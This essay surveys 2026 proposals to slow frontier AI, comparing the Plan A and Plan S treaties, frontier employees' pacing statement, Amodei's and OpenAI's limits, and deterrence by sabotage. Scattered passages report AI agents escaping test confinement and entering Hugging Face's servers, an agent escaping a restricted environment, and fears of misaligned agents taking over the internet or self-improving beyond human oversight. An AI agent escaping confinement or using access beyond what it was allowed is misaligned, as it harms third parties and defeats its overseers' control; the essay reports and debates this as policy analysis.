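The AI Futures Project published a rival proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on July 9, 2026 (reported in Axios' *First look*, 2026). It is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, American leaders make only good decisions, while other countries act as they plausibly would, which includes trying to cheat.

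The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explained how it works in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both can audit. Companies then keep training better models, but only up to a capability limit that both governments raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s development pauses at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where people and other AIs monitor them. Nobody builds superintelligence until everyone is very confident in the results.

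Under Plan A, going too slowly is also dangerous. Arms-control agreements often break down. For example, New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended it. The AI Futures Project assumes a cheating country could hide about 1.5% of its chips, and calculates that a secret project with those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But better chips and methods would gradually make such projects easier. Alexander adds that the risk of other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, accumulates while the world waits for AI that might help prevent them. Alexander thinks these considerations allow a delay of decades but not centuries.

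Both plans require a deal between the United States and China, control over chips and some restraint on research. They differ in what happens once the deal is in place:

| | Plan S | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Development of general-purpose AI | Stops at about the level of existing models | Continues under a rising ceiling |
| Research on better methods | Forbidden or closely monitored | Slowed, with the ideas open to the public |
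| Total computing capacity | The Council may limit growth | Grows about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040 |
| Superintelligence | Possibly decades away | 2040 in the scenario |

The choice depends largely on how long a deal would last. One of Plan A's authors estimates a roughly 35–40% chance that it would collapse or lose most of its force within five years. If it collapsed after three years, researchers would have had the same amount of time under either plan, but they would have had help from better AI under Plan A than under Plan S.

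A collapse could also be worse under Plan A because the plan builds up so much computing capacity. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares that capacity to a city of highly flammable buildings. If the deal failed and developers resumed work on better methods, they could run those methods on thousands of times more compute than before. Plan A also requires officials to judge repeatedly whether the next model is safe, whereas under Plan S they mainly have to keep saying no. In a forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one of Plan A's authors said that Plan S "might even be better".

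Plan A relies on keeping expert-level AIs confined. Days after the plan's release, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a test were inside Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had used far weaker protections than Plan A prescribes, so the incident does not refute the plan, but it shows how much security would have to improve before anyone could trust such confinement with more capable models.

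### What became of the public demands

While researchers drafted these plans, campaigners collected signatures for shorter demands. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published in September 2025, urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It left governments to decide where the lines should be.

With less than four weeks left before the Global Call's deadline, no such agreement exists. The closest is a declaration that AI must stay under human control, which 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted in September 2026. In the same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). In late November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards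 within a year* (2026). Even if governments met that target, they could miss the Global Call's deadline by almost eleven months.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Its signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and right, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. It has drawn more than 71,000 signatures. The number and range of signatories show unusually broad support for the principle, but the statement did not specify who would enforce a prohibition or what its supporters would give up for one.

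No country has adopted the prohibition, but on September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to the US Congress that would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill goes further than the statement because its ban would be permanent. On the same day, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

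The Future of Life Institute asked for measures that each country could take without a treaty. Its president, Aguirre, called on every government to license AI systems before companies develop them, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt recursive self-improvement, and bar companies that break the rules from its market. Barring companies could give even a country with no AI industry some influence, if its market were large enough to matter to them.

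### Objections and replies

A halt would deprive people of any benefits of more capable AI, including medical treatments that might have saved lives. Supporters of Plan S reply that people would keep the AI they already have and could still build specialised systems. This answers only part of the objection, because many of the benefits may come from general-purpose models, which the treaty would freeze.

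Alexander makes a bolder argument for Plan A, that its supervised AIs would be so productive that economies would grow at double-digit or even triple-digit annual rates, and a cure for cancer might arrive by 2035. The slowdown would then still bring more progress than most AI enthusiasts expect. This argument depends on the scenario's economic forecasts and on the claim that superintelligence is near. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* identifies doubt about that claim as the loudest objection to the plan. If the doubters are right, a treaty would impose large burdens to prevent something that was not about to happen. Alexander concedes that the case for Plan A fails if AI is on course to produce only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s.

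Others worry about the power a ban would give its enforcers. Under Plan S, governments would track researchers and punish forbidden work, and American and Chinese inspectors could block a medium-sized training run anywhere in the treaty's territory. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that does what it is told, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also suggest keeping the enforcers' powers narrow and making their work transparent.

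The comparison is a good argument against an unregulated race, but it does not show that the treaty would restrain the countries that enforce it. The Council would review each use of force, but as drafted it acts only by consensus, so it could not rule against an American or Chinese strike unless the country responsible agreed. Other members could recommend changes to the treaty, but only the Council could adopt them. A larger Council that reached decisions by majority vote would be fairer to smaller countries, though the United States and China might then refuse to join.

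Limits on research raise a similar problem. In the forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant wanted penalties for researchers who share new methods, arguing that most past advances spread through free publication. A Plan A author replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method. Each could then use it in secret from the other.

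Critics also ask how a treaty can forbid something that nobody has built or can recognise in advance. Testing whether an AI could destroy humanity is not an option. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft treaty therefore limits compute and treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This largely meets the objection for training, because a developer can count a run's calculations in advance and know whether it is legal, even if the limit forbids many harmless models.

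The rules on research are much less clear. A better method for training a drug-discovery model might also improve general-purpose models, and its inventor might not know until someone tried it. The technical body would decide such cases, and its director could change the boundary immediately, for up to thirty days, when security required it. Officials need that flexibility because the field changes so fast, but it leaves researchers unsure what they may work on and gives more discretion to the enforcers whom the critics already distrust.

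## The case for slowing down in stages, starting with companies and democracies

Both treaty plans depend on a deal between the United States and China, and nobody knows whether they will reach one in time. Another group, which includes the heads of the largest American AI companies, wants to begin with steps that don't require such a deal. Their aim is what they call *pacing*, or deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given capability without necessarily stopping work on it.

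### The employees' statement

The term became common after July 28, 2026, when employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They reasoned that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted the means to slow down in case the world needs them. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, they did not call for a stop or a pause.

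On the first day, 1,134 people signed the open letter, 267 of them anonymously, and the total later passed 1,300. Most work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and a few work at smaller developers such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Mowshowitz relayed an early estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz noted that names from SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, were conspicuously absent.

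OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had also helped shape its wording.

That wording leaves almost everything about pacing open, including how slow development should be, what would trigger a slowdown and who would order it. Even signatories at the same company meant different things. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who leads work on "strategic futures" at OpenAI, said that he and most signatories he knew meant a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

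Nate Soares of MIRI, the institute behind the Plan S treaty, complained that the statement was "softpedaling". The phrase "emerging risks", for instance, could refer to agents that break out of a test or to the end of humanity, and a casual reader would probably think of the first. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and right, because it let people sign without first agreeing on how bad things might get. The ambiguity did attract signatories. Because of it, though, their signatures are good evidence of worry inside the companies but not of support for any particular limit.

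### How well the statement's claims hold up

The signatories offered no evidence for their claims. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, looked for some. It broke the statement into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research and development, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response.

IFP found the most support for the first. The length of software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take people, had been doubling about every seven months. In one open-ended research project on AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. In a simple forecast by METR, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expected full automation by 2028.

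It was harder to tell whether automation was already speeding up progress. Anthropic's tests showed a faster trend beginning with its Mythos models, but in August 2026 the research group Epoch AI found no recent acceleration in its own tests. But in the autumn Anthropic said it had met its internal threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and in late November Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

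IFP called the second claim "plausible" but hard to test. Faster research could bring existing dangers forward and leave less time to prepare, for example if models become able to help design a virus before anyone has a defence against it. It could also leave people overseeing less of the work. IFP added that a company whose internal models are far ahead of those available to the public might gain a great deal of economic or political power, a danger the statement does not mention.

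The third claim depends entirely on what "pacing" means. IFP called the word vague and proposed a conditional definition. Officials would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from that research to spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. A company could keep growing while pacing, which makes the idea much easier to win support for, but this definition would not satisfy anyone who thinks AI is already improving too fast.

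IFP's 23 recommendations are meant to be worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small. They include giving at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and building a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify. Several others would tighten controls on chips to extend the American lead. IFP hopes a longer lead would give the United States more time and leverage, but a Chinese official could easily see the same measures as racing.

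### Amodei's three steps

The statement asked for tools and IFP for preparation. In September, Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the slowdown itself should begin. He proposed three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives an outside team ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team checks that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how models are trained as well as how they turn out.
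2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Some agreements of this kind would raise legal problems, so governments would have to help.
3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

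The steps can overlap or happen in a different order, but there is a reason to start with evaluators. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing depends on rivals learning early when one of them cheats, and evaluators could provide that warning. A company can also take this step alone, without slowing down. Anthropic committed to it immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps to the rest of the industry.

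Lawmakers who had sponsored state AI laws were already pressing for the second step a week before the essay appeared. In a letter posted on the New York State Assembly's website, they called on all frontier developers to immediately set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework with independent checks. They said this would not replace legislation. They turned to the companies because AI might move faster than any legislature.

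Amodei saw little use for a pause in 2023. He compares safety work on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With current models, researchers can watch serious faults develop and test ways to prevent them. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent that time on alignment.

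Time may also be more valuable than it was because AI agents have made alignment researchers much faster. For that reason, one commenter quoted by Mowshowitz, who had once thought slowing down pointless, came to believe that six more months might decide the outcome. But the same agents speed up work on capabilities, so the benefit depends on which kind of research the agents do during the slowdown.

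### Why not stop altogether?

Despite his worries about current AI, Amodei (2026) calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, especially in medicine, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that developers could do so.

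Most of the disagreement with supporters of a treaty comes from that last belief. Amodei thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small". Scher and colleagues, who drafted Plan S, think nobody yet knows what the right choices are for a superintelligence, and that the first serious mistake could be impossible to recover from. Someone who agrees with them will see little use in taking more care with methods that may not work.

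### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, turned the plan into an outline for federal legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

1. *Risk assessments.* A company would assess the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
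2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test every frontier model.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* The access that Anthropic has granted voluntarily would become compulsory for all frontier companies.
4. *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
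5. *Pacing the frontier.* Once a model reached certain capability thresholds, its developer could not continue training or deploy it without matching improvements in safety and security.

The outline would let officials block the training and internal use of models as well as their release, which most existing federal powers do not allow. A law limited to releases would not have covered the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

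Officials would have to follow a defined procedure before blocking a model, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had reason to care about this, because a government order had suspended two of its models for part of June. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, supports the power to block models but doubts that any procedure could remove the contested judgements, because nobody can yet measure these risks well. He would still rather have officials make those judgements than leave them to the companies.

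Amodei wants the fourth principle to prevent what he calls "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor, and that successor builds the next one, with no human involved or able to follow what is happening. He thinks AI may be able to do this soon and that no company should let it. Companies could still use AI in AI research, as they have long done to write routine code, such as code that filters training data.

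Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the outline voluntarily. It adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others.

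### OpenAI's limit on how far AI may go

OpenAI began instead with an international body. In May 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested one that would include China and could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear energy, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In June, days after Anthropic said that the world should have the option to pause, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further. They wrote that one of the body's goals should be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported.

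By September OpenAI was also promising to work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. Its October paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, comes close to Amodei's second step. It describes pacing as joint action by developers, which governments support by changing developers' incentives and monitoring what they do.

On November 30, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for developers to agree on limits to how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what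 the models are doing. As a common measure of progress, OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

Amodei's waiting period would control how fast AI improves, and OpenAI's limit would cap its capabilities. The two could work together, because a limit alone would let every company race up to it, and a waiting period alone would let them keep improving AI indefinitely. Amodei's capability thresholds already resemble what OpenAI has in mind. OpenAI's comparison with people adds a difficulty, because if human ability includes what people can do with the help of AI, the limit would rise whenever the AI improved.

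Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather give up on superintelligence altogether than let people lose control of the future. But Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to a developer that did not. Without those details, other companies do not yet have a specific proposal to accept or refuse.

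### Is it slow enough?

Lifland, who wants a slowdown of many years, thinks Amodei's essay is a step in the right direction but relies too much on what the United States can do alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months.

By Amodei's own figures, a slowdown confined to democracies could put American companies behind China. He hopes for an extra year or two, but Parekh reports that he also puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. A two-year slowdown by American companies would use up that lead if China carried on as before.

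Amodei has two replies. He wants to slow China too by tightening export controls on chips, and he supports three bills that would do so. He also still wants an agreement with China, the third of his steps, though Lifland observed that the second essay says little about it. These two aims may conflict, because Plan S offers access to chips as the main reward for signing a treaty, and a government determined to withhold chips has less to offer.

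The statistician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the whole approach inadequate. He had compared Amodei's first essay to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and proposing to slow to 50, when the only sensible choice is to stop. After reading about the 14-day waiting period, he decided that 85 would have been fairer than 50.

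The comparison leaves out Amodei's reason for continuing, that developers can see dangers further ahead by working with more capable models. They have learned things from recent models that they could not have learned in 2023. But seeing a little further ahead helps only if the danger is not already close, and Amodei himself fears that a misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. That fear is a better reason to follow Häggström's advice than to delay by two weeks.

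### Who benefits from the rules?

Another criticism is that the companies would write rules for their own benefit, which economists call *regulatory capture*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had also promised that coordinated pacing would not cost developers their commercial advantage. That promise makes the plan easier for the leading companies to accept, but it is also what a critic worried about regulatory capture would expect them to want.

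Karpf was responding to Amodei's first essay. The second answers part of the charge by asking for public law. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes, as *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes with approval. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would normally ask for the opposite on both points. The proposal would also exempt small developers, and its waiting period would most burden whichever company had the strongest model.

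The charge has more force against the agreements among companies in the second step. A few rivals that jointly decide how quickly to improve their products could also protect their profits, whatever their motives. The record so far also does not show that restraint costs the leaders much. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced its delay. Investors may simply have welcomed the added safety, but they evidently did not expect to lose much from the delay.

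### Racing while asking for restraint

The people asking for AI development to slow down are also working on it. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and that "right now I kind of wish it was harder". The first goal OpenAI sets out in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* is to build an automated AI researcher, the development that worried the signatories. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, remarked sarcastically that it was a pity nobody was in a position to do something about the pace.

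Anthropic defends its place in the race with a strategy that Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". The idea is that a company at the frontier can show that careful practices are affordable, and competitors will then copy them. For example, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few of these conversations, the companies almost always take more interest in that practice. He admits to "a real tension", because the strategy works best for the leading company, and a company that leads also speeds up everyone else.

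Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic draws its rivals into both a race towards better safety practices and a race towards superintelligence. The first race does not justify the second if even the best practices fall far short of what superintelligence requires. Amodei concedes that a company can still influence others from second place, so the strategy does not require Anthropic to lead. Several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before it went public, and on its first day of trading more than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

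The companies usually argue that slowing down alone would only let someone less careful take the lead. According to Semafor, Amodei said earlier in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that Anthropic could not slow down by itself. Since then both companies have slowed down a little by themselves. OpenAI says that in September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a restricted environment, "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's delay followed in November. These pauses suggest that a leading company can withstand a slowdown of at least a few weeks.

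A company could help even more by convincing others of its restraint. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly leads its rivals to slow down too. Embedded evaluators could supply some of that credibility by confirming that Anthropic leaves each new model out of its capabilities research for 14 days. But the evaluators could not stop Anthropic from ending the experiment, which Amodei has not presented as permanent. A law like the one he proposes would take that choice away from both Anthropic and its American rivals.

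## The case against joint limits: national lead, deterrence and adaptation

A federal law like the one Amodei proposes would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, and many people in Washington would reject it for that reason alone. They want the United States to build the most advanced AI first. Some other opponents of joint limits expect rival states to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. Others think governments should help society adapt to AI instead of trying to slow it down.

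The argument for joint rules holds that the risk is shared, that the leader stands to gain, that slowing down alone is futile, and that an agreement can create confidence. The three groups reject different steps in this argument.

### Staying ahead of China

According to *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026), President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". "Super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI in general. If the winner gains that much, an agreement that gives up the United States' lead is a mistake even if it makes AI somewhat safer.

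The most persistent advocate of this view is David Sacks, who was the White House "AI czar" until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. In January he warned that too much "pessimism" could make America lose the race, as Bove (2026) reported in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*. In June he said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", and that an "FDA for AI" could make it lose the race. (The FDA approves medicines before companies may sell them.) On his figures, a three-month approval process would use up between a third and a half of the American lead if development had to wait for it.

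When the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed well in July, Sacks took it as further evidence against regulating AI. He argued that the United States should win in AI as it had with the internet, by letting companies release products without asking first ("permissionless innovation"), and should address particular risks in a targeted way, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

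An agreement with China could remove the need to race, but supporters of keeping a national lead think it would constrain only the countries that honoured it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls pauses futile because no major power will give up capabilities that its adversaries may be developing, openly or in secret. This worry has some historical basis, since the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then ran a vast secret biological weapons programme.

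People who hold this position therefore reject the claim that an agreement can create enough confidence. With the earlier example's payoffs at L = 20, an American official who thinks Beijing is less than 56% likely to keep the agreement should prefer to race, even while agreeing that both sides would be better off pacing. Thierer still supports some cooperation. He thinks treaties can help against some malicious uses of AI, and he favours constant communication between countries and informal rules, which don't require anyone to stop building.

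Sacks also thinks that companies worried about their own models should act without waiting for a treaty. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the two companies that they *were* the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But he opposed suspending antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel", as well as any approval process that would override product liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its defective products cause. Trump similarly wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice.

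Liability has an advantage over a treaty because it gives each company a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do. The European Union will strengthen that incentive on December 9, when it begins to treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will not have to prove the maker was careless. Liability suits an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which had an identifiable victim and a limited cost. It is a much weaker deterrent against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company owns, because the company can lose only what it has, and it does not deter a catastrophe that would leave no survivors to sue.

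Sacks's two messages are also hard to reconcile. If every month matters in the competition with China, a voluntary slowdown by leading American companies loses the United States as much time as an equally long one required by law.

### What the administration has done

The administration has not consistently followed this advice. In June, for example, it restricted access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models. Sacks objected to such limits, writing that Trump had been right a year earlier to make innovation the way to win and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

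Its diplomacy has been just as uneven. In September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", two days after dismissing any "globalist scheme" to control it. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the same week that the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that even the White House Accord, which relies on companies to regulate themselves, mentions possible future "laws or regulations".

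This suggests that officials who believe in the race still want to be able to stop a particular model when it alarms them, and see some use in talking to the rival. It does not prove that the national-lead argument is wrong.

Marcus agrees in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China is closing the gap with the United States, but he denies that too much American regulation is the reason.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. The United States would therefore lose less of its lead by slowing down alone, but it would still lose some, since Chinese developers also make their own advances.

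### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject both a voluntary moratorium and a national bid for dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They think a moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and that a bid for dominance would fail because rivals would act to stop it. Instead, they expect *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, a name modelled on the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy.

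It is supposed to work like this:

1. One state's project looks likely to produce superintelligence well before anyone else's. The clearest sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves.
2. Rival states conclude that they could not defend themselves against a country that alone had superintelligence. They cannot rely on its promises, and they would also suffer if it lost control of the system.
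3. They spy on the project and begin to damage it, first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres or their power supply.
4. The leading state foresees all this and decides that a bid for dominance will not pay. Because it can threaten its rivals' projects in the same way, they hold back too.

If this is right, the leader keeps little of the gain, because its rivals destroy its lead before it becomes decisive. Fear of sabotage then restrains each side even without an agreement. As *Against racing to AGI* points out, mutual deterrence slows both sides down, unlike a race.

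MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who did the damage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear project and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's as precedents for this kind of sabotage. It also suggests that a standoff over AI based on such threats might arise by default.

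The standoff can be stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can damage it. That may be feasible at present. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier training needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide underground, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. States also need to agree roughly on what would provoke an attack and how to keep a small attack from turning into a war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to discuss their red lines, set out a series of escalating responses, and build data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

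*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, lists forgoing the strongest cybersecurity among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might favour, since this would let rivals watch a project and disable it without missiles. But weak security also helps thieves copy a model and might help a misaligned model escape.

### Would the threat work?

The weakest point of deterrence may be that states cannot reliably see each other's progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a new method that makes the same chips far more useful. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors. A state could also attack by mistake. If China stockpiled chips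 for a national cloud service, for example, the United States might mistake this for an attempt to rush to superintelligence and strike. And if each side expects the other to strike as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, both have a reason to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad information makes any race dangerous, and that their proposals for transparency and inspection would improve the information. This reply is fair but incomplete, because a strategy that depends on attacking the right project at the right time needs good information more than most strategies do.

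Red lines are also harder to draw for AI than for a nuclear attack, which everyone can recognise. AI advances in small steps, and a state may never find one that justifies a military response. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this the "salami slicing problem". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help is a clear enough line. They add that a line can deter without being precise. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

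The events of 2026 support the critics on this point. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each announced that AI was speeding up their research, but neither announcement marked a moment when that research became fully autonomous. An intelligence service watching these companies would have had to decide for itself when to object. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the Plan S treaty, worries that going from autonomous research to superintelligence might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years.

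The threat may also not be credible. Wildeford and Delaney point out that, under its 2018 nuclear policy, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would therefore risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American data centre, and a missile strike would be riskier still. If developers learned to withstand cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. *Against racing to AGI* warns that such a standoff would be dangerously unstable.

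A state might ignore even a threat it believed. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observed that a state that gives in loses its programme, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well carry on. If sabotage has a 90% chance of success, carrying on offers a 10% chance of winning the prize. To deter the state, a successful attack would have to do further damage worth more than a ninth of the prize, because 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. That would be a great deal of damage if the prize were world dominance.

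Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats are useful even against a state determined to race, because they force it to spend money on protection, steer it away from the riskiest methods and reveal its intentions. A state that gives in may also benefit, because its rivals have to stop too. Described this way, MAIM sounds more modest and more believable than a guarantee against superintelligence.

Delaney multiplies his estimates for three conditions that MAIM depends on and gets about a 25% chance that all of them hold. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would do enough damage to delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. These are one person's judgements,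 and Delaney acknowledges that the steps are not fully independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead to agreements rather than permanently replace them. They think a state will accept inspections only when rivals can already threaten its projects, and they want unilateral spying and sabotage to develop into verification and enforcement. Plan S also resorts to sabotage and military strikes if everything else fails, and differs mainly in that its supporters want the treaty to come before the threats.

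Some strategists at RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, want instead to make an attack less tempting. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on how the superpowers steadied their nuclear rivalry. It proposes making the systems that AI depends on more resilient, to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. A country confident of surviving a rival's breakthrough has less reason to bomb the rival's data centres.

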